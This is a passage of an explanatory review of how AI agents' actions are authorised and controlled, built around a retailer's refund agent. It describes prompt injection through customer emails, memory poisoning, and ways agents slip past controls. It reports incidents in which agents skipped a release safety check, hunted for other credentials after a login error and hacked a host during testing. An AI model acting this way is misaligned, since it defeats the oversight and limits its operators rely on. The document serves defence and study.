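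Ordinary code in the harness can compare the $180 refund with the $100 limit. It then returns a message that refunds above $100 need approval, without passing the call to the MCP client. The model receives the message as a tool result and can ask a member of staff for approval. Progent, a research system that the review describes, works this way, checking the name and arguments of every tool call against a written policy. It can allow the call, deny it or offer an alternative. The harness also has the history of the run, so it could detect if the model responded to the refusal with two refunds of $90.

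Surapani and colleagues criticise approval prompts that only ask whether to allow an action, because the person answering can't tell what led to it. For the coffee machine, the prompt should include the amount, the price in the order record and the text that triggered the request. Like warnings, approval prompts lose their effect if there are too many.

A gateway can apply the limit to all the retailer's agents at once, but it may have no record that a manager has already approved the $180 refund. The harness would have to attach proof of the approval in a form the gateway can check, or the gateway would block a legitimate refund.

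The payment company receives every refund request for its accounts, whether from an agent, a script or an employee. It may refuse to return more than the customer paid, but a $180 refund for a $180 coffee machine would pass that check. The $100 limit is the retailer's rule, and the payment company can enforce it only if it offers limits on individual credentials. If it doesn't, the retailer can put the rule in its refund server and keep the payment credential only there. An agent or script that bypassed the server would then have no credential to use.

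Three of the four places can stop the $180 refund because the rule depends on a number in the call. Surapani and colleagues describe a harder case. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send the user's salary information to an outside address. The assistant first tries to look up the salary. A check denies the call because the user gave access only to the calendar and the request came from untrusted text. The assistant then tries to send the email, and the check denies that too because the user never allowed the assistant to send anything. The system records both decisions, and the user can confirm the denial, allow the action once or allow a narrower version.

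Neither denial requires software to recognise the invitation as an attack, but the result depends on where the check is. A gateway in front of the email service would have only a valid token and an outside address, so it would have to block all outside email or let this one through. A check in the harness could give the full reason if the harness tracks where text came from. If a sub-agent contacted the email service directly, only a check at the service itself would be certain to stop it. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks in several places. Their trace is a constructed example, not a test of a working system, so it explains the design but doesn't measure how often it would succeed.

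The $98 refund prompted by a hidden line in a customer's email is closer to the calendar case than to the coffee machine. A $100 limit would let it through at all four places. To stop it, the retailer would need a rule that the amount must come from the order database. The refund server could enforce this rule by looking up the price itself and ignoring the model's figure.

### A policy in a commercial product

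Amazon Bedrock Agents, a hosted platform, shows how much a real policy can leave out. An agent on Bedrock can call functions in Lambda, Amazon's service for running small programs, and each function has a policy on who may run it. Going by the description in Surapani and colleagues, the policy for a refund function would contain the following, in plain words:

- **Allow:** the agent's service role may run this function.
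- **Optional conditions:** the request comes from the retailer's Amazon account, and from this particular agent.

Amazon's permission system evaluates every call, so an agent without the right role cannot run the function, whatever its instructions are. But the policy has no field for the refund amount, so it can't allow a $62 refund and block a $180 one. The retailer has to write the $100 limit into the function's own code. The policy also doesn't identify the customer or staff member the agent is acting for. Surapani and colleagues report that Google's and Microsoft's platforms also set permissions for operations rather than tasks.

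### Seven requirements, and the one that nothing meets

To compare such systems, Surapani and colleagues propose seven requirements for authorizing agents' actions. They use published work to rate ten kinds of mechanism, from access tokens to sandboxes, against these requirements.

| Requirement | What it would mean for the retailer | What the review finds |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | It can trace a refund to the people and agents behind it | Largely possible within one organisation, but not between organisations |
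| Explicit delegation | The agent's authority names the permitted refunds, recipients and period | The parts exist, but there is no shared vocabulary for tasks |
| Narrowing authority | A sub-agent that judges damage cannot issue refunds | Some mechanisms do this, but another company's service cannot verify it |
| Limits on combined use | The agent cannot assemble information that its task does not require | No mechanism meets it |
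| Limits in time | Authority ends when the customer cancels the return | Tokens expire by the clock, not when a task ends |
| Enforcement during the run | Independent software can refuse the $180 call | Working systems exist, but there is no standard way to cover every call |
| Tamper-resistant records | The agent cannot erase the record of a refusal | Largely possible within one organisation, but not between organisations |

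The unmet requirement concerns actions that are harmless one at a time but can cause harm together. An assistant with permission to read a calendar, a location history and a contact list could combine them to infer a relationship that none of them records, even though each call passes its check. Information-flow controls, which track where data goes, and tokens that record an action's history were rated as partly meeting the requirement. The other eight kinds of mechanism were not. Surapani and colleagues found nothing that limits the total use of information to what the original task needs.

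Amounts are easier to limit, which may make progress look greater than it is. In another of their examples, an agent pays $847 for a flight to Tokyo when the user's limit is $1,500. Existing credentials can include that limit, but they have no standard way to state that the money is for this flight, that this user requested it, and that the permission lasts only until the user cancels.

Surapani and colleagues propose these requirements and do not claim that the list is complete. Two of the researchers assigned the ratings independently, then discussed their differences. A rating of "none" means they found no such mechanism in the literature they reviewed, but a company could have built one without publishing it.

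### Which actions can be undone

If software wrongly refuses a refund, the customer has to wait, but if it wrongly allows one, as with the mistaken $98 refund, the retailer needs outside help. The help available depends on the endpoint.

Two databases can both offer a tool called "delete order", but one may hide the record for 30 days while the other may erase it at once. The harness sends the same call to both and receives the same confirmation, so the operator has to find out how each endpoint behaves before giving an agent access to it. An MCP server can also offer a "cancel refund" tool, but the tool will work only if the payment company allows cancellation.

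Payments become harder to undo as they progress. The payment company may be able to cancel a refund that it hasn't yet sent. Once the money is in the customer's account, the retailer may have to request a new payment, which the customer can refuse. Cryptocurrency transfers are harder to reverse, and Stein found a growing number of tools for making such transfers. Stein also mentions agents that deleted live databases, which a good backup can restore, and exposed patient records, which a backup can't make private again.

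Sometimes the retailer may not know whether there is anything to undo. If the connection breaks while a server is replying, the latest revision of the Model Context Protocol requires the client to send the call again as a new request. If the payment company has already processed the first request, the customer would receive $360 for the coffee machine, unless the refund server or the payment company recognises the repeat.

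The retailer can have its refund server hold each refund for an hour before sending it on. During that hour, staff can stop a mistaken refund without anyone else's help, but the customer waits slightly longer.

Surapani and colleagues recommend that a person give fresh approval for each action with serious consequences, including payments, deletions, messages to outsiders and changes to permissions. Low-risk reading can go ahead with a narrow token and a log. It is reasonable to refine these groups by whether the endpoint can undo the action. A $40 refund that the payment company can cancel until midnight may not need a manager's approval, but a $40 cryptocurrency transfer probably does.

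## What does control over an agent's data and memory give?

Someone who controls an agent's data can influence its actions without access to its tools or credentials. For example, a manager who approves a $140 refund probably looks at the same order record that the agent read. If the price in that record is wrong, both will get the refund wrong, and every check on the tool call may still pass.

The retailer's agent uses three kinds of data. *Business records* are the orders, payments and customer accounts in the retailer's databases. *Retrieved documents* are texts that a search finds for the task, such as the returns policy, a kettle manual or old emails. *Memory* is information that software stores in one session and brings back in later ones, such as a note that a customer prefers store credit.

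| Data | Who can write it | Who can read it | Who can correct it | Who can delete it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business records | Staff and the retailer's own programs | Staff and agents with database access | Staff with editing rights | The retailer, once it no longer needs them for its accounts |
| Retrieved documents | Anyone whose text gets into the search index, including customers who send email | Depends on whose rights the search uses | The author or the source's owner | The source's owner, though a copy may stay in the index |
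| Memory | The model or a separate memory program, and indirectly anyone whose text they process | The model, in later sessions | The operator, if the product displays the entries | The operator or the memory supplier |

A stranger cannot normally add an order to the database but can email the retailer. If the agent stores a note based on that email, deleting the email will not delete the note.

### How an agent finds a document

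In the simplest form of retrieval, software converts each passage of text into a list of numbers, chosen so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. It converts the question in the same way and adds the closest passages to the model's context. The search happens once, before the model starts the task. If a customer writes that a kettle's lid won't shut, the search may find three kettle manuals and miss the policy on faulty goods.

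*SoK* (Mishra, Niroula et al., 2026), a survey of retrieval methods, describes how later systems let the model search again using what it has already found. In agentic retrieval, search is a tool, and the model decides when to use it, what to search for and whether the results are good enough. This helps with questions that need several documents, but text found by the first search can influence the second. Adding more documents to be safe can also hurt, because models often overlook relevant material in the middle of a long context.

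### Whose rights the search uses

An agent can run a search with the access rights of the person asking or with its own account. If it uses the person's credential, the results are limited to documents that person could open. If it uses its own account, the results can include anything the agent might need for any task, so something else has to keep material the person isn't allowed to see out of the reply.

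Suppose the customer with the broken kettle asks whether other people have had the same problem. The agent searches the whole helpdesk archive with its own account. It finds an email from another buyer of the same kettle, with her name and address, and an internal note that staff should waive the return if a customer threatens to dispute the payment. Both rank highly because they are relevant. If the model uses them in its reply, the customer learns a stranger's address and a way to get a refund without returning anything.

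No one has attacked the system in this example. The helpdesk software recorded the retailer's agent reading the retailer's archive, which looks entirely proper.

A search with the customer's access rights would have returned only that customer's emails and the public help pages. But the agent also needs the internal refund policy, which customers can't open. The retailer could split the search, using the customer's identity for customer data and the agent's account for a small set of policy documents. For an assistant that serves staff, the obvious choice is to search with the user's rights, although this exposes past mistakes in granting access. An employee may never notice that they were given access to the payroll folder by accident, but an agent searching for them could find it in seconds.

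### One stream of text

Even when an agent can read only certain data, the text it does read may make it take unwanted actions. Web developers faced a similar problem with SQL injection, in which a database runs text typed into a form as a command. They solved it by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command.

Language models don't separate instructions from data, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A model predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it, whether that text came from the operator or a stranger. Training and special markers can make it less likely to follow a stranger's instructions, but David C thinks it may never be possible to prevent prompt injection fully, as it is with SQL injection.

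Whether an instruction is a prompt injection depends more on where it came from than on how it is worded. "This order needs no lookup" is a legitimate instruction from the retailer's returns team but an attack if a customer hides it in an email, so a filter that examines only the words can't tell the two apart. Anyone who can write to a source that the agent reads has some influence over what the agent does.

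Surapani and colleagues add that the possible damage depends on the authority the agent has when it reads the text, not on how sophisticated the text is. They also argue that a filter with a small failure rate is not enough for irreversible actions, because an attacker can keep trying. If a filter missed 2% of attempts at random, someone who sent 100 emails would have an 87% chance of getting at least one through.

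David C recommends giving a model that processes a party's information only that party's privileges, a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, a retailer's agent reading a customer's email could request a refund but not issue one. That would be safe, but the retailer would need another way to issue refunds.

### Checking authority and origin together

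Surapani and colleagues propose two graphs, one tracing authority and the other tracing information, which allow a less drastic rule. When the agent calls a tool, the first graph determines what authority is available, and the second determines whether that authority may be used on the basis of the content behind the call.

A check on authority alone would allow the mistaken $98 refund. But a rule against acting on any outside text would also block honest requests, because a customer's email prompts almost every refund. The retailer needs a rule that considers both authority and the origin of the text. For example, a customer's text may start a refund and identify the order, but may not set the amount or choose the account that receives the money.

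Surapani and colleagues turn this into three design principles. Every piece of text in the context should have a label showing its source. An agent with permission to read untrusted text should not also have permission to make changes in the same session. The software should apply stricter rules to any argument that comes from an untrusted source. The second principle would be difficult for the retailer, whose agent starts nearly every session by reading a customer's email and would need fresh authorization for each refund.

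### A design that tracks origin

FIDES, a system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built at Microsoft, enforces rules of this kind without relying on the model's judgement. Each piece of data has labels that can list who may read it and who could have written it. When software combines two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, the labels combine as follows:

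```
readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)
writers(x and y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)
```

Only people allowed to read both pieces may read the result, and anyone who could have written either piece could have influenced it. FIDES can then apply two policies before a tool call. The first requires a call with serious consequences to come from a trusted context and have trusted arguments. The second lets data go only to people permitted to read it. In the kettle example, the second policy would keep the other buyer's email out of the reply, because the customer with the broken kettle isn't permitted to read it.

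Nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced a model's output, so the software has to assume that all of them did. A single untrusted email therefore makes everything that follows untrusted, which blocks most useful actions. FIDES avoids this by putting untrusted text into a variable and showing the main model only the variable's name. The main model can pass the variable to a tool without reading the text, or have a second model, which has no tools, answer a question about it. If the answer can only be yes or no, a policy may allow the main model to see it, because one bit leaves little room for an instruction.

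For the broken kettle, this could work as follows:

1. The harness stores the customer's email in a variable and looks up the sender's three recent orders.
2. The second model reads the email and picks the order it concerns. Its answer can only be one of the three.
3. The main model calls the refund tool with the price from the order database.

The hidden line about $98 reaches only the second model, which has no way to pass on an amount. The email could still cause a refund for the wrong order, or contain a lie about the damage. The retailer would have to write a policy that accepts a choice among three orders from an untrusted source. It would also have to treat the customer's email as outside data, because FIDES assumes that messages from its user are trustworthy.

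Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and chat software. The table gives their results with GPT-4o. The completion rates are simple averages over the four settings, and the attack counts leave out cases the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
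|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES, checks switched off | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 50% |

With every attack stopped, the agent completed 34 percentage points fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. Hiding text in variables recovered some of the tasks that an ordinary agent failed once the checks were added. Using a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised FIDES's completion rate on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%. But many of the failures were intended. Several banking tasks, for example, asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the checks are meant to prevent.

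The zeros are less impressive than they look because the labels covered every entry point in advance. Costa and colleagues labelled a data field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, whereas a retailer would have to work out for itself which fields a stranger could write to. FIDES also doesn't prevent attacks that only corrupt text, such as an email that makes the second model return an empty summary.

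CaMeL, an earlier design from Google and ETH Zurich, controls the agent's plan more strictly. It turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads any outside data, so text that arrives later can supply values to the program but cannot add steps. CaMeL then checks each tool call according to where the data came from, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains.

This is a serious limitation if the agent can't know the steps in advance. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this, and included helpful instructions from third parties, such as a request to log in before paying. CaMeL let no attacks through but completed none of the tasks. An unprotected GPT-4o agent completed 53% of them, and 38% of the attacks on it succeeded.

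Li and colleagues blame CaMeL's fixed plan. Missing policies could also be part of the reason. *AutoDojo* (2026), another benchmark paper, left CaMeL out of its tests on these tasks because CaMeL needs extensive policies for each set of tasks. Li and colleagues did not test FIDES. The best of the four system-level defences they tested was DRIFT, which can revise its plan. With GPT-4o, it completed 30% of the tasks and kept successful attacks below 1%.

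*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) gives up the guarantee so that agents can complete more work. Its software learns from an agent's earlier runs where the arguments of legitimate calls usually come from, and uses a language model to judge unclear cases. Across AgentDojo and AgentDyn, it blocked 94.3% of otherwise successful attacks and allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs. Nobody has to write policies by hand, but the software relies on the agent to report where each argument came from. The retailer might accept the risk of a missed attack for drafting replies. For payments, where an attacker can keep trying, it would want a fixed rule as well.

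### Memory that someone else wrote

Tracking where data came from becomes harder when an agent has memory. A sentence from a customer's email can become part of a summary, and the agent can use that summary weeks later as if it were its own knowledge. If the software hasn't kept the sentence's origin label, nothing shows that an outsider wrote it. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) extends origin tracking across sessions and agents, but its tool examines runs offline and doesn't block calls as they happen.

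*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured how much damage a false memory can do. The researchers gave six models documents, such as news articles and legal filings, that contained text designed to plant a false memory about the user. The attacker had no access to the memory or to later conversations. The researchers then measured separately whether the system stored the false memory, whether it retrieved it in a new session, and whether the model acted on it.

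The results below are for 200 false memories meant to change an agent's actions. In the first column, the model managed its own memory. The second column covers later tasks on a related subject and counts only cases in which the memory was in the context.

| Model | Stored the false memory | Acted on it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 80% |
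| Kimi K2.6 | 81% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 60% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 stood out because it rarely stored the false memory and often refused outright. But once the memory was stored, the model acted on it more than half the time. It is therefore best to stop a false memory before the system stores it.

Retrieving only relevant memories did little to protect the agents on related tasks. A separate model that selected these memories retrieved the false ones for 94–98% of related tasks, but only 13–18% of unrelated ones. When a separate program also decided what to store, the whole attack succeeded in 3–66% of related tasks, depending on the model, and in at most 5% of unrelated ones. The researchers also tried 25 of their successful attacks on live products, and 24 planted the false memory in both ChatGPT and Claude. This shows that the problem exists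 outside the laboratory, but it doesn't measure how common the problem is, because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked.

The software around the model greatly affected how many false memories it stored. GPT-5.5 stored fewer when the researchers presented documents and memory tools the way Claude's or Gemini's software does. Better instructions also helped, but not reliably. For false memories about a user's preferences and beliefs, one set of instructions cut Kimi K2.6's storage rate from 95% to 6%, but the rate rose to 65% after the researchers adapted the attack.

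*MemPoison* (2026) found a similar weakness in ten agents without defences, which followed corrupted memories in 55–67% of cases. Memories that came from tool results or other agents did more harm than those from a user's messages. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), storing and retrieving memories freely helps agents with long tasks but gives attackers more opportunities.

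The retailer could require staff to approve any memory that affects refunds, and could store each memory's source with it. If it later found a malicious email, it could delete every memory based on that email. This is harder with products such as Mem0, in which a separate program decides what to remember. Pulipaka and colleagues point out that such a program may run only after the agent has processed the text, too late for a defence in the conversation to intervene.

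### The owner of the source

None of these defences helps if the owner of a source stops the agent from reading it. An owner can restrict access through its terms, limits on how fast software may read, or prices. Slack, Salesforce's workplace chat service, used the first two in 2025.

Suppose the retailer's staff discuss difficult returns in Slack, and its agent checks their messages to see whether a colleague has already promised a refund. The agent reads the messages through Slack's API, an interface for other software, under a restricted licence from Slack. Slack had already prohibited developers from using data collected by their apps to train language models.

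Slack introduced new API terms on 29 May 2025 and applied them to existing apps from 30 June. Slack's *API Terms of Service updates* (2025) made the Slack Marketplace, where Slack reviews apps, the only appropriate channel for distributing apps commercially. It also announced tighter rules on how apps store, use and share data. Slack's *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025) limited new apps outside the Marketplace, and new installations of existing ones, to one request a minute for channel history and replies, with at most 15 items per request. At that rate, reading a channel with 100,000 messages would take more than four and a half days.

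Slack's pages conflict on apps that customers had already installed. This notice exempts existing installations, but another copy from Slack (2025) applies the limits to them too, and gives both 2 September 2025 and 3 March 2026 as the date. The version with the exemption is probably the later one. The rule is clearer for apps that customers built themselves. Under Slack's *Clarifying rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025), internal apps created before 29 May keep their old limits. If the retailer had built its own agent by then, the agent could keep reading Slack data at the old rate, while a competitor that bought one a month later might face the new limits.

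Suppliers had to change their products. Plain, which makes customer-support software, announced in its *Slack Integration Update* that it would stop importing replies in threads that began before its bot joined the channel. Dust, which sells AI agents for companies, started working with Slack on a Marketplace listing, but reported that the Marketplace's terms prohibit bulk indexing and enterprise search. If so, a listing removes the rate limit but doesn't let a supplier build its own search index of a customer's messages.

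Slack said it wanted to protect customers and prevent "unsanctioned data scraping and abuse". Zulip's *Who owns your Slack history* (2025) quotes and rejects this reason, arguing that Salesforce wants control over the AI tools customers use with their own conversations. Zulip competes with Slack, so it has an interest in that reading. But it fairly points out that Slack could have warned customers about unreviewed apps and let them decide. The risk Slack describes is also real, since an outside index of a company's messages is another place they can leak from.

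By October 2025, Slack (2025) had put a Real-Time Search API into limited release and made a Data Access API generally available. A search interface returns results for each query instead of a copy of the archive, so whoever runs the interface controls retrieval. The retailer's staff could still write, edit and delete their messages about returns, but an outside supplier's agent would depend on Slack to find the message promising the refund.

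## What does the model decide, and what does the software around it decide?

Suppose the retailer's agent has found everything it needs to deal with the broken kettle: the email, the order record and a colleague's Slack message. The model now picks the next step, such as issuing a refund or asking the customer a question. The harness determines most of the rest, including what text the model receives, which tools it can pick from, whether a person must approve its choice, how much the run may cost and when it ends.

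### What the harness controls

*Orchestral AI* (Roman and Roman, 2026) describes a small framework where these settings are easy to find. A developer builds an agent from a model, a list of tools and a context, and sets a maximum number of rounds (eight in the paper's example).

Short programs called hooks run before and after each tool call. A hook that runs before the call can approve, reject or change it, and a single rejection blocks it. One built-in hook lets some commands run automatically, requires the user's approval for others and always refuses the rest. The framework also adds up the cost of every model call, so a developer can write a hook that refuses further calls once a run goes over budget.

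Hooks that run after a call can shorten or summarise the result before the model reads it, which can change the model's decision. If a long order record ends with a note that a colleague has already refunded the kettle, and a hook cuts off that note, the model may refund it again.

Tool designers can also separate the values the model fills in from those it never sees. The retailer could let the model supply the order number while the refund tool takes the customer's identity from the login. An email then couldn't cause the model to change the identity, because the model can't set it.

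### How a model learns whose instructions count

The harness sends the model instructions from several parties. These instructions sometimes conflict, so developers train their models to rank them. OpenAI and Anthropic publish the rules they train their models to follow.

OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that every instruction has a level of authority, and that when two conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. OpenAI's hard rules are at the top, and nobody else can override them. Instructions from developers, OpenAI's word for operators, come next, followed by those from users. Defaults apply where these instructions don't cover a situation. Some defaults, such as truthfulness, can be changed only by an explicit instruction, while others, such as tone, can also change based on cues in the conversation.

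Under this ranking, the retailer's instruction to get approval for refunds over $100 takes priority over a customer's demand for a $180 refund. The customer can still ask for a shorter reply, because no higher-ranked instruction forbids it. But the ranking only settles conflicts between instructions. The hidden line in the $98 refund contained a false price, and if the retailer hasn't told the model where prices must come from, that line may not conflict with any higher-ranked instruction.

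OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. It now has five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). The ranking has hardly changed, according to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi's newsletter comparison of the old and new versions. A new section requires the model to support human oversight, correction and shutdown. The model also must not get around a prohibition by delegating the action.

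OpenAI's guidance on side effects favours reversible actions and avoiding unpleasant surprises. OpenAI moved this guidance from the top level to the user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. The retailer's user may be a customer it knows nothing about, so it would be safer for the retailer to put its own rule on irreversible actions in the operator's instructions.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) contains Anthropic's rules for its Claude models. Anthropic names itself, operators and users as the "principals" whose interests and requests Claude has to weigh. It can also issue more specific guidelines, for example on medical advice or connecting tools. Claude should put these ahead of being helpful in general, but they should never conflict with the constitution. As thezvi points out, Anthropic puts more emphasis on character than OpenAI does, and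 less on rules of action. This difference probably matters most in situations that neither company anticipated.

A developer can train a model on such rules by giving it examples of conflicting instructions and rewarding the responses that follow the ranking. OpenAI also uses deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of the rules and trains it to reason about them before replying. Either way, the model depends on the harness to identify who wrote each instruction. In Claude Code, for instance, a sub-agent receives its task as a user message even though another agent wrote it.

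### Why a trained tendency is not a check

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully follow the Model Spec. Training can't cover every situation, and it may lag behind changes in the rules or accidentally teach something that contradicts them. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then act differently in a new situation. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's tests of how well its models follow the rules. These tests can show that violations are becoming rarer, but they can't guarantee that any particular refund will follow the policy.

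A check in code, such as a $100 limit in the refund server, gives the same result however the customer phrased the email. The retailer can test it in a minute and read the rule that produced a refusal. It makes sense to let the model judge unusual cases and use code to limit the consequences of its decisions.

### Managed Agents: from one container to three parts

How much the surrounding software can guarantee depends on how engineers arrange it. Managed Agents, a hosted service that Anthropic described in April 2026, is a useful example because Anthropic also explained what went wrong with the service's first design, which kept everything in one container.

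Besides losing sessions when a container failed, engineers struggled to find out why a session was stuck. A bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a dead container all looked the same in the event stream. To learn more, engineers had to open a command line inside the container, but it often held a customer's data too, so in practice they couldn't debug it. The harness was also designed on the assumption that everything it needed was in the container, so customers who wanted an agent to work inside their own private network had to connect that network to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves.

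Anthropic then split the system into three parts that communicate through a small set of functions:

| Function | What it does |
|---|---|
| `execute(name, input)` | Sends an input to a named sandbox or tool and returns text |
| `provision({resources})` | Sets up a new sandbox from a standard recipe |
| `emitEvent(id, event)` | Adds an event to the session log |
| `wake(sessionId)` | Starts a new harness for an existing session |
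| `getSession(id)` | Retrieves the session's log |
| `getEvents()` | Retrieves selected parts of the log |

If the harness crashes while the model is processing the kettle refund request, `wake` starts a new harness, which retrieves the log and continues from the last event. If the crash comes after the payment company sends the $62 but before the harness records the result, the refund server still has to recognise a repeated request, as it does after a broken connection.

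The log also helps with tasks too long for the model's context. A harness usually summarises or drops old text in these tasks, which loses the original permanently if nothing has stored it. In Managed Agents, the harness can reread parts of the log, such as the events just before a refund.

A person investigating the refund can do the same, but the log may differ from what the model read, because the harness can rearrange or shorten events before passing them to the model. The service keeps a session's history unless the customer deletes it, according to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026). The retailer should therefore restrict who can delete sessions, so that an employee can't erase the evidence of a bad refund.

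Anthropic keeps credentials away from generated code in two ways. For code repositories, the setup process uses an access token to copy the repository and connect it to the sandbox, so the agent can send and receive code without handling the token. For tools that use the Model Context Protocol, the tokens stay in a vault outside the sandbox. The model's call goes to a proxy, an intermediary program that fetches the right token and contacts the service without revealing the token to the harness.

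This prevents theft, which was a serious risk in the first design because an attacker with the tokens could have started new sessions without restrictions. A prompt injection can't make the agent reveal the retailer's payment credential, but it may still make the agent misuse it by calling the refund tool, since the proxy will supply the credential for that call.

Anthropic reports that the new design cut the median wait for a first output by roughly 60% and the 95th percentile, the wait that only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed, by over 90%. The company does not give the actual wait times.

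Customers can now run the sandbox on their own infrastructure while Anthropic runs the harness. The retailer's files and generated code would then stay on its own machines, but the retailer would still depend on Anthropic to run the loop.

### Controls that assume a weak model

Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rushed to finish tasks as it neared its context limit, so they changed the harness to reset the context. When they used the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the resets were useless because that model didn't rush.

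In this case, an outdated assumption about the model only wasted some effort, but one in a security control is more dangerous because everything may appear to work until a model gets around the control. Anthropic applies this argument to narrowly scoped credentials, which limit the damage only to the extent that the model can't find a harmful use for the access that remains. Models are getting better at finding uses for the access they have.

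Filters for dangerous commands have the same weakness. Orchestral includes a hook that blocks known patterns, such as the usual command for deleting a folder and its contents. A more capable model could respond by writing a short program that deletes the folder another way, even without bad intentions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples, adapted from the company's internal incident log, of agents that were too eager to finish a task. One agent failed a safety check before a software release and tried again with an option that skipped the check.

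Removing the means of doing harm is more durable than predicting how a model will use them. For example, if an access token is kept out of a sandbox, code running there can't use it. But this assumes that the sandbox works, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* notes that OpenAI has disclosed that one of its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing.

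The retailer should therefore retest its controls whenever it changes models, even if the new model gives better answers. The $100 limit itself works only if the agent doesn't split a larger refund into smaller ones. A limit on total refunds per order would remove this dependence on the agent's behavior.

### Four ways to stop a run

Suppose the retailer discovers at noon that its agent is refunding the wrong orders. It could end the harness, destroy the sandbox or revoke the agent's credentials. The model's supplier could also withdraw the model. Each of these stops something different:

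| Action | What stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| End the harness | New model calls and tool calls from that loop | Programs already running in the sandbox, and requests already sent to other services |
| Destroy the sandbox | Generated code and access to its files | The loop and any tools outside the sandbox, including refunds |
| Revoke credentials | New calls that need those credentials | The loop, the sandbox and tools that use other credentials |
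| Withdraw the model | New decisions by that model | Running programs and requests already sent; the harness may also switch to another model |

Destroying the sandbox would do little to stop the refunds, because the refund tool doesn't run there. In Managed Agents, it might stop the coding work only briefly, because the model can request a new sandbox.

Ending the harness goes further, but a new harness can still resume the session from the log. This feature helps a run recover from accidents, but it can also restart a run that someone meant to stop. To prevent this, the retailer needs to end the session itself, or at least block automatic restarts. Credentials also remain valid after the harness ends, so any other program that holds them can still use them.

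A gentler method is to signal the harness to stop. Orchestral's web interface sets an interrupt flag, which the loop checks as it carries out tool calls. This avoids corrupting the conversation, but the loop stops only when it reaches the next check. Orchestral's command-line interface doesn't offer interrupts.

Revoking the payment credential is probably the retailer's best first step, because it blocks new refunds from every run that uses the credential. It would also block any staff software that shares the credential, which is a good reason to give agents their own. After the credential is revoked, the agent may look for another. In another of Anthropic's examples, an agent that ran into a login error searched its environment for other tokens it could use.

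Roman and Roman designed Orchestral so that a developer can change suppliers in one line of code and continue a saved conversation with another company's model. This is convenient during an outage, but it also means that the run may only pause if one supplier refuses to keep providing its model.

After revoking the credential, the retailer could end the session and copy the log and the sandbox's files before destroying the sandbox. It would then have to ask the payment company which refunds had already gone through. OpenAI's rule that models should support shutdown may make a model less likely to resist these steps, but the steps should work even if the model ignores the rule.

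### Do people read what they approve?

Many operators rely on a person to catch a bad action before any of this is needed. The best recent data on how well that works comes from Claude Code, which used to ask for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, then put the figure at 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

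Most requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Other figures are more worrying. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Only 143, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

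The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. Real users may do better. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline over a session, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most approval requests with *auto mode*, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews the agent's riskier actions. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans from 14 August, and said in October that it would extend this to most of its Claude apps.

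In auto mode, code in the harness makes sure that the classifier reviews an action, but the classifier's decision depends on a trained tendency and can be wrong. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of these misses, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

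The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. This makes it less likely to approve something because of the agent's arguments or instructions in a malicious document, but it also leaves out some useful facts. If the retailer used the same design, the classifier could read the customer's email and the call for a $98 refund, but not the $62 price in the order record.

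Anthropic has an interest in showing that auto mode is safer than manual approval, and its evidence from real use is weaker than its evidence from the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Another model also rated the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

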